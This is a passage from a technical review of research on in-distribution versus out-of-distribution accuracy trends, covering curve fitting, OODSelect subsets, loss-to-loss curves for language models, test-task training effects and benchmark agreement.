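A controlled experiment links the curve to the training data. Liang and colleagues trained models to separate things that fly from things that stay on land, using pictures of birds, planes, horses and cars. They kept the number of pictures in each class and the numbers of vehicles and animals constant, but varied how strongly vehicles were associated with one class. A stronger association produced a more pronounced curve. Models that rely on the same misleading feature also agree too often, so estimates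 of OOD accuracy based on their agreement would be too high.

A narrow sample can make such a curve look straight. Let x and y be majority and minority accuracy on the probit scale, and suppose that every model lies exactly on the invented curve

y = (x − 0.5)²/2 − 0.5.

The table shows the straight lines that three researchers would fit if each sampled models evenly along part of the x axis.

| Majority accuracy of the sampled models | Slope | R-squared |
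|---|---|---|
| 50% to 69% | −0.25 | 0.94 |
| 93% to 98% | 1.25 | 0.997 |
| 50% to 98% | 0.50 | 0.79 |

The researcher with the most accurate models would report an almost perfect rising line. At 50% majority accuracy, that line predicts 3% minority accuracy, but the curve gives 35%. The researcher with the weakest models would report an inverse correlation.

More generally, let u be the distance from the middle of the sampled range, which extends h either way. If the curve is y = cu² + su plus a constant, then

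R² = 1 / (1 + (4/15)(ch/s)²).

For a given local slope s, a smaller h brings R-squared closer to 1, even if the whole relationship is strongly curved. Measurement error has the opposite effect, because scatter lowers R-squared more in a narrow sample. A researcher who suspects a curve should therefore compare slopes in different parts of the accuracy range, with enough models in each part to estimate them well.

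### Typical models and all reachable models

A developer who wants to know whether ID accuracy will help choose a model needs a sample of models with pretraining data, tuning effort and checkpoint selection rules similar to those of the candidates. The grid used by Wenzel and colleagues is a reasonable example for 2022, since it starts from public networks and includes settings that worked well for each architecture. R-squared and prediction error are useful for such a sample because its mix of models resembles the one the developer will face. A developer choosing among current models would need a new sample.

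To find out whether high ID accuracy guarantees high OOD accuracy, researchers need to search deliberately for exceptions. The search should include models made with unusual optimisers, auxiliary tasks, pruning methods and diversity losses, even if few people would deploy them. R-squared means little for such a set of models, because researchers can change it by adding more models of one kind. The highest and lowest OOD accuracies found at each level of ID accuracy are more informative.

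Such a search also needs limits. Liang and colleagues point out that choosing at random between two models for each picture can produce any point on the straight segment between them on a plot of raw accuracies. In the invented example, an equal mixture of the weakest and strongest models has 74% majority accuracy and 54% minority accuracy, whereas the curve gives 31% minority accuracy at that majority accuracy. If the population includes every such mixture, it fills the region between the original points, so the models no longer lie on a curve. Setting a minimum ID accuracy and excluding random mixtures would restrict the search to models that someone might use.

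Naganuma and colleagues' collection falls between these two kinds of population. Its settings range more widely than most developers would try, but the search favoured high ID accuracy and did not look for unusual OOD behaviour. The number of models in each part of the plot therefore depends on the search procedure, so an R-squared from this collection would apply to a developer's models only if the developer searched in much the same way.

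## Choosing which shifted test examples to average over

OOD accuracy is an average over test examples, and accuracy on different examples can relate differently to ID accuracy. Across the same set of models, OOD accuracy can therefore rise with ID accuracy on a whole test set but fall with it on a subset. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* reports inverse correlations on whole test sets, but an inverse correlation on a subset appears only after someone has selected the examples, so the method of selection matters.

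### One picture at a time

Kaplun, Ghosh and colleagues (2022), in *Deconstructing Distributions*, measured how models of increasing accuracy did on a single picture. They trained many copies of a network, tested each at many points in training, and recorded how often the copies labelled the picture correctly at each level of ID accuracy, p. The resulting curve, A(p), is the picture's accuracy profile.

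They sort pictures into four types. Even weak models get easy pictures right, and even strong models get hard ones wrong. On compatible pictures, A(p) stays close to p. On non-monotone pictures, accuracy falls over some range as ID accuracy rises. To identify these, Kaplun and colleagues add up all the falls in the profile,

∫ max(0, −A′(p)) dp,

and call the picture non-monotone if the total is above 0.1. In one example, a picture labelled "Dalmatian" also shows a football. Only the more accurate models recognise the ball, and this leads them away from the correct label.

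For networks trained the same way, OOD accuracy at ID accuracy p is the average of the profiles of all the OOD pictures. If a share e of the pictures is easy, a share c is perfectly compatible and the rest are hard, OOD accuracy is e + cp, a straight line with slope c. Non-monotone pictures can lower the slope without making it negative.

Overall OOD accuracy can rise with ID accuracy even when accuracy falls on most of the shifted pictures. Suppose a weaker model has 70% ID accuracy and a stronger one has 90%. Going from the weaker model to the stronger one, accuracy falls from 80% to 76% on 60 of every 100 shifted pictures and rises from 50% to 80% on the other 40. Overall OOD accuracy then rises from 68% to 77.6%.

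Dividing a test set by subject may not reveal such differences. When Kaplun and colleagues kept only the dog images in ImageNetV2, accuracy on them still closely tracked ImageNet accuracy.

In the toy model from Recht and colleagues, each picture has a difficulty and each classifier has a skill. Kaplun and colleagues prove that a more skilled classifier is then at least as likely to be right on every picture. Pictures with non-monotone profiles contradict this, so the toy model can give the correct line for an average while being wrong about individual pictures.

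### Test sets that models helped to build

ImageNet-A is a simple case of a model shaping the OOD test set, because it consists of pictures that a ResNet-50 got wrong. When Taori and colleagues plotted models' accuracy on ImageNet-A against their accuracy on ImageNet, the trend bent at about the ResNet-50's ImageNet accuracy. Models below that point scored very low on ImageNet-A, and accuracy rose steeply among models above it.

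A filter that keeps only the pictures one model gets wrong can cause such a bend. Suppose the candidate pictures come from the ID distribution and the models are perfectly ordered, so that each model correctly classifies every picture that a weaker model does. If the filtering model has accuracy μ₀, a model with accuracy μ scores 0 on the remaining pictures when μ ≤ μ₀, and (μ − μ₀)/(1 − μ₀) when μ > μ₀. With μ₀ = 76%, models at 70%, 80% and 88% score 0, 17% and 50%. If the models' errors were independent, each would keep its usual accuracy and there would be no bend.

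The bend therefore depends on the filtering model and on how similar the other models are to it. Filtering with a stronger network would probably have moved the bend to the right. A single straight baseline fitted across the bend would give misleading effective robustness values.

Kaplun and colleagues used several models to build CIFAR-10-Neg, a test set with a falling trend. They started with the CINIC-10 test set. Miller and colleagues had found a very tight rising line on the full set.

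Wrongly labelled pictures tend to have falling profiles because better models are less likely to give the wrong label. To remove them, Kaplun and colleagues fine-tuned a CLIP model on CIFAR-10 and discarded every picture where its prediction differed from the label. They then trained several ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10, used them to score the remaining pictures, and kept the 100 most non-monotone pictures from each of the ten classes.

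As CIFAR-10 accuracy rose from 60% to 80%, accuracy on these 1,000 pictures fell by about 20 points. The drop was expected for ResNet-18, because Kaplun and colleagues had used it to choose the pictures, but DenseNet-121 showed the same trend even though they had not used it.

For pretrained models, accuracy on CIFAR-10-Neg rose with CIFAR-10 accuracy. The CLIP result is partly due to the filter, which removed every picture that the fine-tuned CLIP model missed. The ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121 networks pretrained on ImageNet are better evidence, because they were not used in the filtering. The falling trend also appeared in a different architecture, but not in models with different pretraining.

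This fits the profiles that Kaplun and colleagues measured on the ordinary CIFAR-10 test set. ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121 had similar profiles when trained from scratch. Pretraining changed both profiles and removed most of the falls. Two architectures are a small sample, though, and accuracies of 60% to 80% are low for CIFAR-10, so the result may not apply to the best models trained from scratch.

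### Searching for a falling trend

Salaudeen and colleagues developed OODSelect, a method published in October 2025 that searches an existing OOD set for a subset with an inverse correlation. It starts with a table of correct answers. If there are N models and d OOD examples, Zᵢⱼ is 1 when model i gets example j right and 0 otherwise. A selection sⱼ is 1 if example j is in the subset and 0 if it is not. The accuracy of model i on the subset is

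aᵢ(s) = Σⱼ Zᵢⱼsⱼ / Σⱼ sⱼ.

For a chosen subset size S, the aim is to make the correlation between Φ⁻¹(acc_ID) and Φ⁻¹(a(s)) as low as possible. There are far too many subsets to test them all. OODSelect therefore lets each sⱼ take any value between 0 and 1 and uses gradient descent to minimise

corr(Φ⁻¹(acc_ID), Φ⁻¹(a(s))) + λ(S − Σⱼ sⱼ)².

The second term keeps the total close to S. The models and their ID accuracies stay the same, and only the OOD examples in the average change.

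Salaudeen and colleagues randomly divided the models, using 60% to select examples, 20% to choose the best settings for the search, and 20% to measure the final correlation. The image models covered more than 35 architectures, from AlexNet to vision transformers, with different pretraining and training settings.

In the Terra Incognita wildlife photographs, the correlation was 0.89 on all 6,122 pictures from the OOD location but −0.77 on a selected 1,000. For chest X-rays, Salaudeen and colleagues took models trained on four collections and tested whether they could detect any abnormality in images from a fifth. The correlation was 0.86 on all 71,433 OOD images and −0.60 on a selected 55,000, according to their plot. Their detailed results give −0.46 for a subset of that size and −0.83 for 50,000 images, so the trend is clearly negative on a large majority of the X-rays.

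The table uses the detailed results. Except for the smaller Terra Incognita subset, each row shows the largest subset that Salaudeen and colleagues list with a correlation of about −0.3 or lower. The rank correlation (Spearman's) compares the order of the models, so a few extreme models affect it less than they affect the ordinary correlation. The last column gives the ordinary correlation on a subset of the same size, made up of the examples that models most often got wrong.

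| OOD test set | All examples | Subset size | Selected subset | Selected subset, by rank | Most misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 0.85 | 55,000 (77%) | −0.46 | −0.32 | 0.84 |
| CivilComments | 0.98 | 25,000 (47%) | −0.96 | −0.73 | 0.98 |
| Tissue, hospital 4 | 0.99 | 35,000 (27%) | −0.54 | −0.28 | 0.92 |
| Tissue, hospital 5 | 0.80 | 60,000 (41%) | −0.62 | 0.28 | 0.54 |
| Terra Incognita | 0.89 | 1,000 (16%) | −0.77 | −0.22 | −0.24 |
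| Terra Incognita | 0.89 | 1,500 (25%) | −0.40 | −0.54 | −0.22 |
| VLCS (everyday objects) | 0.95 | 800 (30%) | −0.33 | −0.43 | −0.23 |
| PACS (sketches) | 0.81 | 250 (6%) | −0.30 | 0.35 | 0.19 |

Salaudeen and colleagues say that using rank correlations doesn't change their conclusions. That holds for the X-rays and the toxic comments, but for hospital 5 and PACS the ordinary correlation is negative and the rank correlation is positive. A few models with extreme accuracies probably produce the negative correlations on those two subsets. PACS offers very little evidence of a falling trend, because its ordinary correlation is also weak and the subset contains only 250 sketches.

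The search can miss good solutions, so when it finds only a small subset, a larger one may still exist. For hospital 4, it found correlations of −0.91 with 1,000 tissue patches and −0.99 with 5,000, but 0.07 with 2,500. Choosing 2,500 of those 5,000 patches at random would probably have given a more negative correlation.

### Random and difficult examples

Salaudeen and colleagues also tested random subsets. At the sizes in the table, these had nearly the same correlation as the full test set, so a falling trend does not come merely from using fewer examples.

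The second control used the examples that models most often misclassified. Difficulty alone doesn't have to reverse a trend, since all the models could lose accuracy on hard examples while keeping the same ranking. *Understanding out-of-distribution accuracies through quantifying difficulty of test samples* (2022) gives each example a confusion score based on models' class probabilities, and attributes much of the OOD accuracy drop to a larger share of high-confusion examples. It also distinguishes background cues tied to one wrong class, such as sea with ships, from weaker cues shared by several classes. A sea background seems more likely to produce a falling trend, because models that learn the cue better would make the same mistake more often.

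The control is informative for large subsets but less so for small ones. The correlation was −0.99 on the 30,000 X-rays chosen by OODSelect and 0.26 on the 30,000 most misclassified. On the 1,000 most misclassified X-rays, both the ordinary and the rank correlation were 0.00, probably because hardly any model got any of these images right, so accuracy barely varied between models.

The correlation was also negative on some sets of the most misclassified examples, reaching −0.44 on 7,500 X-rays. Salaudeen and colleagues write that these examples rarely reverse the trend as the OODSelect examples do. They conclude that their method does not confuse spurious correlations (misleading features that help on the ID data) with general difficulty, such as label noise.

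The control does not rule out label errors. In a task with two classes, a model that classifies 70% of images correctly will match the label on 30% of the mislabelled ones, and a model that classifies 90% correctly will match it on only 10%. OODSelect looks for examples like these, on which more accurate models score lower. The X-ray collections also follow different annotation guidelines, which could have the same effect without anyone making a mistake. Asking radiologists to relabel a sample of the selected images, without telling them which images OODSelect chose, would help separate these explanations.

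A minority of mislabeled images can reverse a subset's trend. Images that every model gets right or every model gets wrong add to the subset's size without changing the sign of its slope, so a smaller number of images with falling profiles can make the slope negative.

### Testing the subsets on other models

OODSelect would find a strong inverse correlation even in random answers if the same models were used for selection and testing. Suppose that 1,080 models, or 60% of the 1,800 in the X-ray experiment, guessed at random on every X-ray. Across these models, correctness on each image would correlate slightly with ID accuracy by chance. Keeping the half of the images with negative correlations would give an overall correlation of about −0.98 for these models, but about 0 for new models. It is therefore essential to test on separate models. Salaudeen and colleagues did so and still found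 negative correlations, which this kind of chance selection cannot explain.

The test models still came from the same population as those used for selection. A random split can put two nearly identical ResNet-50s in different groups. If the trend on the selected examples depends on behavior specific to ResNet-50s, the test will confirm the trend without showing that it applies to other designs.

The rule for deciding how many models are enough checks that the estimate is stable for the sampled population, but not that the population is diverse. Salaudeen and colleagues require enough models that adding one more changes the correlation by less than 1%. This took about 1,010 models for VLCS and 610 for the tissue data, and they trained more than the rule required. They also prove that, when accuracies stay away from 0 and 100%, adding one more model changes the correlation by at most a constant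 divided by the number of models. A large enough collection of near-copies would therefore satisfy the rule.

Salaudeen and colleagues tested architecture separately by assigning each model family to only one group. ResNets, for example, were used either for selection and validation or as test models, but never for both. The correlations changed in strength, but they say the conclusions did not change. Their example is the chest X-ray dataset, which has the strongest falling trends, so it gives less reason to expect the same result on Terra Incognita or PACS.

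Zero-shot vision-language models such as CLIP, the most dissimilar models tested, had the opposite result, with positive correlations on the selected examples. The weakest correlation across subsets was 0.62 on VLCS, 0.78 on PACS, 0.84 on Terra Incognita, 0.94 on the X-rays and 1.00 on the tissue data.

Salaudeen and colleagues warn that this does not show that vision-language models resist spurious correlations. The ID and selected examples may both be unfamiliar to these models, or both may have been in the pretraining data. Either explanation implies that the falling trend depends on what the models trained on, as it did for CIFAR-10-Neg, where pretrained networks had a rising trend.

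A stronger test would keep the published subsets fixed and evaluate models that weren't used to select them, built by other teams with new architectures, training methods and pretraining data. Researchers should report the trend for each group of models separately. Zero-shot models should form their own group, because testing them answers a different question from testing new models trained on the same ID data.

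Such a test would still use the same pictures. The experiment held back models but not pictures, so it can't show whether new pictures of the same kind would produce a falling trend. To find out, researchers would need to describe what the selected pictures have in common, then collect new ones that fit the description.

### What the selected examples have in common

In Terra Incognita, the selected pictures include partly hidden bobcats and infrared photographs, while the excluded ones include daylight photographs of bobcats in the middle of the frame. This contrast is easy to understand and would be simple to test at another location, but a few examples can't show how well it describes all 1,000 pictures.

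The X-rays come with medical and demographic records, so the selected subset can be compared with the full set more broadly. The proportion of images with no finding was 38% in the full set and 39% in the subset, so a change in class frequency is unlikely to explain the reversal. The proportion with the label "Pleural Other", which covers some conditions of the lining around the lungs, rose from 61% to 68%. Sex, race and the presence of support devices also differed significantly. With tens of thousands of images, however, even a small difference can be statistically significant, and a difference in frequency doesn't show that a model relied on the feature. It would be better to test whether models with higher ID accuracy do worse across all patients with a given condition or device.

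Salaudeen and colleagues also found that subsets of different sizes overlapped more than random choices would, although they selected each subset separately. They measured the overlap with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of examples in both subsets by the number in at least one. The overlap shows that the method selects examples consistently, but because every search used the same objective and the same table of answers, it is only weak evidence that the examples share a meaningful feature.

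Automatic descriptions were less helpful. Those generated by language and vision models included frost, motion blur and reflections for Terra Incognita, which seem reasonable, but also "x-ray or radiographic" for VLCS, a collection of photographs of birds, cars, chairs, dogs and people. Salaudeen and colleagues acknowledge that the results were inconsistent. Choosing the OOD examples farthest from the ID ones in CLIP's representation did not reproduce the negative correlations either, so unusual appearance alone does not explain them.

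The correlations also don't measure the size of the effect, because points can lie close to a nearly flat line. In the X-ray data, the 55,000 selected images outnumber the remaining 16,433 by 3.3 to 1. If raw accuracy falls on the selected images but rises overall, it must rise more than 3.3 times as steeply on the remaining images as it falls on the selected ones. The loss for most patients could therefore be small compared with the gain for the rest.

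MIT EECS's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* states the result more strongly, saying that some of the best models at the first hospital were the worst on up to 75% of patients at the second. A correlation of −0.46 or −0.60 doesn't establish that, and a hospital would need the accuracies of individual models to judge the harm. Salaudeen and colleagues are more cautious in the NeurIPS proceedings abstract, where they write that the usual positive correlation "can be" an artefact of averaging, whereas the preprint has "is often".

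### Choosing benchmarks that lack a line

A related proposal is to choose whole test sets that reveal reliance on spurious correlations. Salaudeen et al., in *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, identify one condition for this: a non-causal pattern that helps on the ID data must reverse, or become much weaker relative to noise, on the OOD data. They show that benchmarks with such a reversal do not have a strong positive correlation between ID and OOD accuracy.

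*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* extends the argument by giving necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to expose this reliance. When the conditions hold, accuracy-on-the-line disappears. The paper's audit found that most leading OOD datasets show accuracy-on-the-line, which suggests they are poor tests of robustness to spurious correlations. It recommends finding better tests by looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic, that change the relation between misleading features and labels.

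This is a good reason not to treat a high score on an ordinary benchmark as proof that a model ignores misleading features. But a line can also appear because the sampled models hardly differ in how much they rely on the misleading feature. On the same examples, the trend rose for the zero-shot models and fell for the trained ones. Whether a test set exposes a weakness therefore depends partly on the models tested, so a benchmark's makers should say which models they used to check it.

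If researchers choose benchmarks because out-of-distribution accuracy doesn't rise with in-distribution accuracy on them, they can't use those benchmarks to estimate how common inverse correlations are. To estimate that, they would have to choose the out-of-distribution examples before seeing any model's results.

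## Sampling language models

Researchers who test image classifiers can usually name a training set and a matching ID test set. This is rarely possible with language models, because each developer assembles its own training text and often keeps it secret. Researchers therefore tend to plot language models' scores on one benchmark against their scores on another, their loss on some reference text, or the computation used to train them. As with image classifiers, the trend depends on which models are sampled, but it is harder to check how similar the training text is to the benchmark.

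### Loss-to-loss curves

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its loss on a text is the average of −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next, so a lower loss is better. A loss-to-loss curve plots models' losses on one body of text against their losses on another, with one point per checkpoint.

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, fitted such curves with a formula from earlier work:

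L_y ≈ K(L_x − E_x)^κ + E_y.

Here L_x and L_y are a model's losses on the two texts. E_x and E_y are the lowest losses that any amount of training on the given data could reach, and K and κ are constants. Subtracting E_y and taking logarithms gives

log(L_y − E_y) ≈ log K + κ log(L_x − E_x),

which is a straight line with slope κ. The transformation plays the same part as the probit scale does for accuracy. But the probit scale is fixed in advance, whereas E_x and E_y are estimated separately for each curve, so this formula can fit a wider range of shapes.

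In the main plots, the horizontal axis is loss on held-out text from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. The vertical axis is often loss on the correct answers to benchmark questions. This loss leaves out the wrong answers, so it can fall while accuracy stays the same. One Mamba model never beat chance on ARC-Challenge, a set of grade-school questions, although its loss on those questions followed the curve well.

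### Changing one factor at a time

Mayilvahanan and colleagues used more than 6,000 checkpoints, with 200 to 800 for a typical curve. They trained models with two very different architectures, Llama (a transformer) and Mamba (a state-space model, which carries a running summary of the text), and added public models with up to 20 billion parameters. To measure the effect of training data, architecture or tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens), they compared models that matched on the other two. Among their own models, they varied size, optimiser settings and context length (how much text the model reads at once).

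To measure how far a change moved the curve, they took the area between the old and new fits over a range of two bits per byte. The area was 0.22 for a change of training data, 0.01 for the tokenizer, and 0.02 for each of architecture, size, optimiser settings and context length. The average vertical gap between the fits was therefore 0.11 bits per byte for training data and 0.01 for architecture.

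The table compares models of about 420 million parameters after about 8 billion tokens of training. The averages cover five held-out texts and five benchmarks.

| Training text | Architecture | Average loss, held-out text | Average loss, benchmarks | Loss, MMLU | Loss, HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | Mamba | 3.63 | 3.88 | 2.14 | 3.01 |
| FineWeb-Edu | Llama | 3.58 | 4.04 | 2.24 | 3.02 |
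| C4 (general web pages) | Mamba | 3.61 | 4.75 | 5.04 | 2.94 |
| C4 | Llama | 3.58 | 4.78 | 5.33 | 2.95 |
| The Pile, uncopyrighted part | Mamba | 3.41 | 4.70 | 4.51 | 3.23 |
| The Pile, uncopyrighted part | Llama | 3.41 | 4.68 | 4.46 | 3.26 |

The FineWeb-Edu and C4 models have nearly equal losses on held-out text, but the C4 models do much worse on the benchmarks. MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects, accounts for about two-thirds of the benchmark gap for Mamba and more than four-fifths for Llama. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, the C4 models do slightly better. Which training text is better therefore depends on the benchmark. Similarly, Nguyen and colleagues found that no web dataset was best on every image shift they tested.

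### How the design differs from the vision studies

The conclusion matches what Fang and colleagues found for CLIP, but the experiments differ. Unlike Miller and colleagues, Mayilvahanan and colleagues had no pairs of ID and OOD test sets with the same classes, so they compared every held-out text with every test. Their curves mostly show how skill at predicting web text carries over to answering questions, so the task changes as well as the data.

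The choice of horizontal axis raises the problem that Shi and colleagues found with ImageNet. Models trained on FineWeb-Edu have a loss of 2.90 on its held-out text, compared with about 3.3 for models trained on the other two collections, and this advantage alone would separate the curves. Mayilvahanan and colleagues report that using C4 for the horizontal axis does not affect their results, but such an advantage could separate the curves with either dataset. The averages in the table are more convincing because the held-out texts include some from all three training sources.

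The vision studies tried a wider range of training recipes. Miller and colleagues, for example, varied the learning rate far more widely than the language-model experiment, which compared only 0.0003 with 0.003. Most runs with the Adam optimiser did not converge, and Mayilvahanan and colleagues left them out. Many of the points also come from checkpoints of the same runs, so they are not independent.

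One group of public models deviated from the curves that other models with the same architecture and training data follow. Mayilvahanan and colleagues suggest the reason may be weight tying, which means that these models use the same weights to read tokens in and to predict them. They also cite a method that gradually deepens a network during training and changes how loss relates to benchmark accuracy. Training data had by far the largest effect in their sample, but the sample covers only standard training, and the models they trained themselves are tiny by current standards.

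### Older and newer models

Training data can also differ in how closely they resemble the test task. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, distinguish this from leaked test questions. A model trained on thousands of multiple-choice questions can do better on a multiple-choice benchmark without having seen any of the benchmark's questions. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues regard such training as legitimate, or at least unavoidable, but it makes comparisons between models misleading.

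They tested 56 base models, meaning pretrained models without later training to follow instructions, ranging from 70 million to 70 billion parameters. The horizontal axis was the computation used in pretraining, C, estimated as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. They fitted

A = α max(0, log C − c) + θN + r,

where A is accuracy, r is the accuracy of random guessing, and c is the point above which accuracy starts to rise. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones. The coefficient θ is therefore the average gap between newer and older models at equal computation, much as effective robustness is a gap at equal ID accuracy.

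Newer models scored 7.3 points higher on MMLU and 19.1 points higher on GSM8K, a set of math word problems. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then fine-tuned every model on the same task data, either about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks or about 600,000 math problems. The older models improved much more than the newer ones, and both gaps shrank to about half a point. The researchers also evaluated the same fine-tuned models on five other tests, with these results.

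| Benchmark | Gap before (points) | Size of gap after (points) | Still statistically significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 7.3 | 0.5 | No |
| GSM8K | 19.1 | 0.5 | No |
| MMLU Pro (ten answer choices) | 3.6 | 2.4 | Yes |
| MATH, hardest level | 1.6 | 1.3 | Yes |
| Big Bench Hard | 2.5 | 1.5 | No |
| GPQA | 1.4 | 0.2 | No |
| MuSR | 1.5 | 0.0 | No |

The fine-tuning data may have suited some of these tests poorly. For example, most of its multiple-choice questions had four options, and when Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues cut MMLU Pro to four options, the gap fell from 4.9 to 1.6 points and was no longer significant. The estimates are also less precise than half a point suggests. In a related regression, the standard error of the remaining gap was 0.9 points on MMLU and 3.2 on GSM8K, so a real difference of several points on GSM8K could remain.

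Two further experiments support the explanation. Fine-tuning only the older models produced gaps of 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K between them and untouched copies, close to the gaps between old and new models. Changing the question format also produced a gap. ARC and HellaSwag are normally scored by the probability a model assigns to each answer as a continuation of the question, and in this format the two generations differed by at most 1.2 points. When the same questions were presented with lettered options and models had to answer with a letter, the newer models led by 12.0 points on ARC and 11.4 on HellaSwag.

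A plot of MMLU against the usual version of HellaSwag could therefore show newer models above the line for older ones, even if the newer models had learned no more about the subjects. The FineWeb-Edu models' advantage on MMLU may partly have the same cause. If Mayilvahanan and colleagues used the usual MMLU format, in which models answer with a letter, educational pages may have helped by containing more quizzes as well as more facts.

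Training date was also correlated with other differences between the models. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues regrouped the models by whether they had trained mainly on English or on English and Chinese. The bilingual group led by 9.2 points on MMLU and 12.5 on GSM8K, and training all models on the same task data reduced both gaps to about one point. Of the 20 models in their list dated after November 2023, eight belong to the Qwen series, so the size of the original gap probably depends a good deal on that one developer. The researchers partly account for this by clustering standard errors by model family.

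Whether the original gap counts as an artefact depends on how people will use the models. Choosing the newer models in this sample would help little if the user plans to fine-tune on a large set of similar problems, but someone using a model without fine-tuning would benefit from its earlier training on such problems. The adjustment could also hide a real difference in ability if training on 600,000 mathematical problems gives every model most of what the test requires.

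### Benchmark agreement and the chosen models

Developers of a new benchmark often check whether it ranks models in the same order as an established one. In *Do These LLM Benchmarks Agree?*, Perlitz, Gera and colleagues (2024) tested how much this agreement depends on the models compared, using results up to January 2024 from more than 40 benchmarks.

Their clearest case compares Chatbot Arena, which ranks chatbots by people's votes, with MT-Bench, a test of conversations with several turns. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, the share of model pairs that the benchmarks put in the same order minus the share that they put in opposite orders. A random sample of 20 models gave τ = 0.87. Depending on how many models they included, τ ranged from about 0.65 to 0.99, so the same two benchmarks could appear to agree moderately or almost perfectly.

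Small samples make such swings likely. Five models form ten pairs, so if the benchmarks rank one pair in opposite orders, τ drops from 1 to 0.8. With 20 models there are 190 pairs, and one such reversal lowers τ only to 0.99. Perlitz and colleagues found that the standard deviation of τ between random choices of models approached 0.25 in the smallest samples.

The range of ability among the sampled models also matters. Benchmarks agreed less on models with neighbouring ranks than on the same number of models drawn at random from the whole list, and the difference was larger for smaller samples. Agreement also fell substantially as the comparison narrowed to models nearer the top. Some of this may come from measurement error, because a benchmark that can't reliably separate its top three models won't reliably rank them in the same order as another benchmark.

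Perlitz and colleagues recommend using at least ten models, sampling them at random from the whole range of sizes, architectures and training methods, and reporting agreement within groups of 5, 10 and 20 neighbouring models. Following their sampling advice reduced the standard deviation of the results from 0.31 to 0.20. Adding a combined reference benchmark and a threshold based on other benchmarks' agreement reduced it to 0.10. A random sample from a public list may still lack variety, because a developer that has released many sizes of the same model will be heavily represented.

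Newer studies have much larger tables of results, but the number of models behind each correlation can still be small. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) matched each of 132 benchmarks with the one that best predicted it, and the median absolute correlation was 0.97. A match required at least five models with scores on both benchmarks. Some high correlations between unrelated kinds of benchmark were based on very few models, in one case only five frontier models, and the paper attributes these correlations to which models were in the sample.

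Searching for the best match makes this worse. With five models and normally distributed scores, two unrelated benchmarks have about a 7% chance of a correlation of at least 0.85, positive or negative. A search through 20 unrelated benchmarks has about a 75% chance of finding at least one such match. Most of the 132 matches may not be accidental, but each correlation should be reported with the number of shared models.

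Missing results limit how many models two benchmarks have in common. *Submodular Benchmark Selection* (2026) uses a public table of 83 models and 49 benchmarks in which only 33.8% of the scores are present, and describes it as having too few shared models to estimate correlations well. If the gaps were random, two benchmarks would share about nine models on average. The gaps are probably not random, because the scores come from papers and developers' model documentation, and developers choose which benchmarks to report. The model population therefore differs from one pair of benchmarks to the next.

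### One pattern across many families

The strongest evidence for a common pattern comes from *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024). They collected scores on eight benchmarks for 77 base models from 21 families, each a series such as Llama 2 released in several sizes. The training data varied widely and included web text, synthetic text and code.

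They used principal component analysis, which finds a few weighted combinations of the scores that capture most of the differences between models. The first combination, roughly a measure of general ability, accounted for nearly 80% of the variation. Two more, which emphasised reasoning and programming, brought the total to about 97%. Within a model family, general ability rose nearly linearly with the logarithm of training computation, with R-squared above 0.9. They also report that this approach predicted GPT-4's performance on tests of agents (models that carry out tasks in several steps) from the results of models weaker than GPT-3.5.

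This seems to conflict with the finding that training data move the curve, but a shared set of abilities does not imply a shared line. In their model, S is a list of a model's abilities, C is its training computation and B_i is its result on benchmark i:

S ≈ θ_f log C + ν_f,

B_i ≈ γ_i · S.

The weights γ_i are the same for every family, but θ_f, the rate at which each ability grows with computation, and ν_f, its starting level, depend on the family f. If we plot benchmark 2 against benchmark 1, the models in a family lie near a line with slope

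(γ₂ · θ_f)/(γ₁ · θ_f).

If there is only one ability, θ_f cancels and every family has the same slope, but it generally doesn't cancel if there are two or more. Suppose a knowledge test measures general ability g, and a coding test measures 0.8g + 0.6p, where p is programming skill. For each tenfold increase in computation, an ordinary family gains 10 points in g and none in p, while a family trained largely on code gains 5 in g and 10 in p. The families then follow different lines, even though two abilities describe every model exactly. The ordinary family gains 8 points on the coding test for every 10 on the knowledge test, a slope of 0.8, and the code family gains 10 for every 5, a slope of 2.

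Ruan and colleagues also acknowledge that this kind of analysis depends heavily on the chosen models and benchmarks. A very wide range of model sizes makes general ability look more important. If general ability accounts for 80% of the variation in one sample, it would account for only 50% in a sample with half the spread in general ability and the same spread in everything else.

More recent results for vision-language models show how much of a raw correlation can come from this spread. *Benchmarking Multilingual Document Understanding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.66 between tasks across 45 models. After controlling for each model's average score on the remaining tasks, the correlation fell to 0.09. The adjusted correlation was 0.38 between tasks designed to test the same kind of capability and 0.07 between the others. Among models of about equal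 overall ability, a high score on one task would therefore do little to predict scores on most of the others.

### Deciding what counts as a separate model

Language models are often built from other models, so names and release dates do not reliably show how many independent cases a sample contains. The instruction-tuned and chat models listed by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues include four built on OLMo 7B, and four versions of Vicuna built on two Llama models. Each was trained further separately, but models with the same base share all its pretraining data. A researcher testing whether a trend holds across training sources should not count models with the same base as separate sources.

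Training on another model's outputs can create a similar connection between models with different base weights. A student model may reproduce its teacher's tendencies and some of its mistakes, so two students of the same teacher may resemble each other even if different companies released them. Developers don't always say which model generated their synthetic data, so a researcher may not be able to group these models correctly.

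Grouping by family also helps show whether a trend holds within families or only between them. *Are Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) uses Qwen3 models, Qwen2.5 models and a mixed set to check whether shortened benchmarks preserve model rankings. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) includes a check on model era, and *DV-Lens* (2026) leaves out one family at a time.

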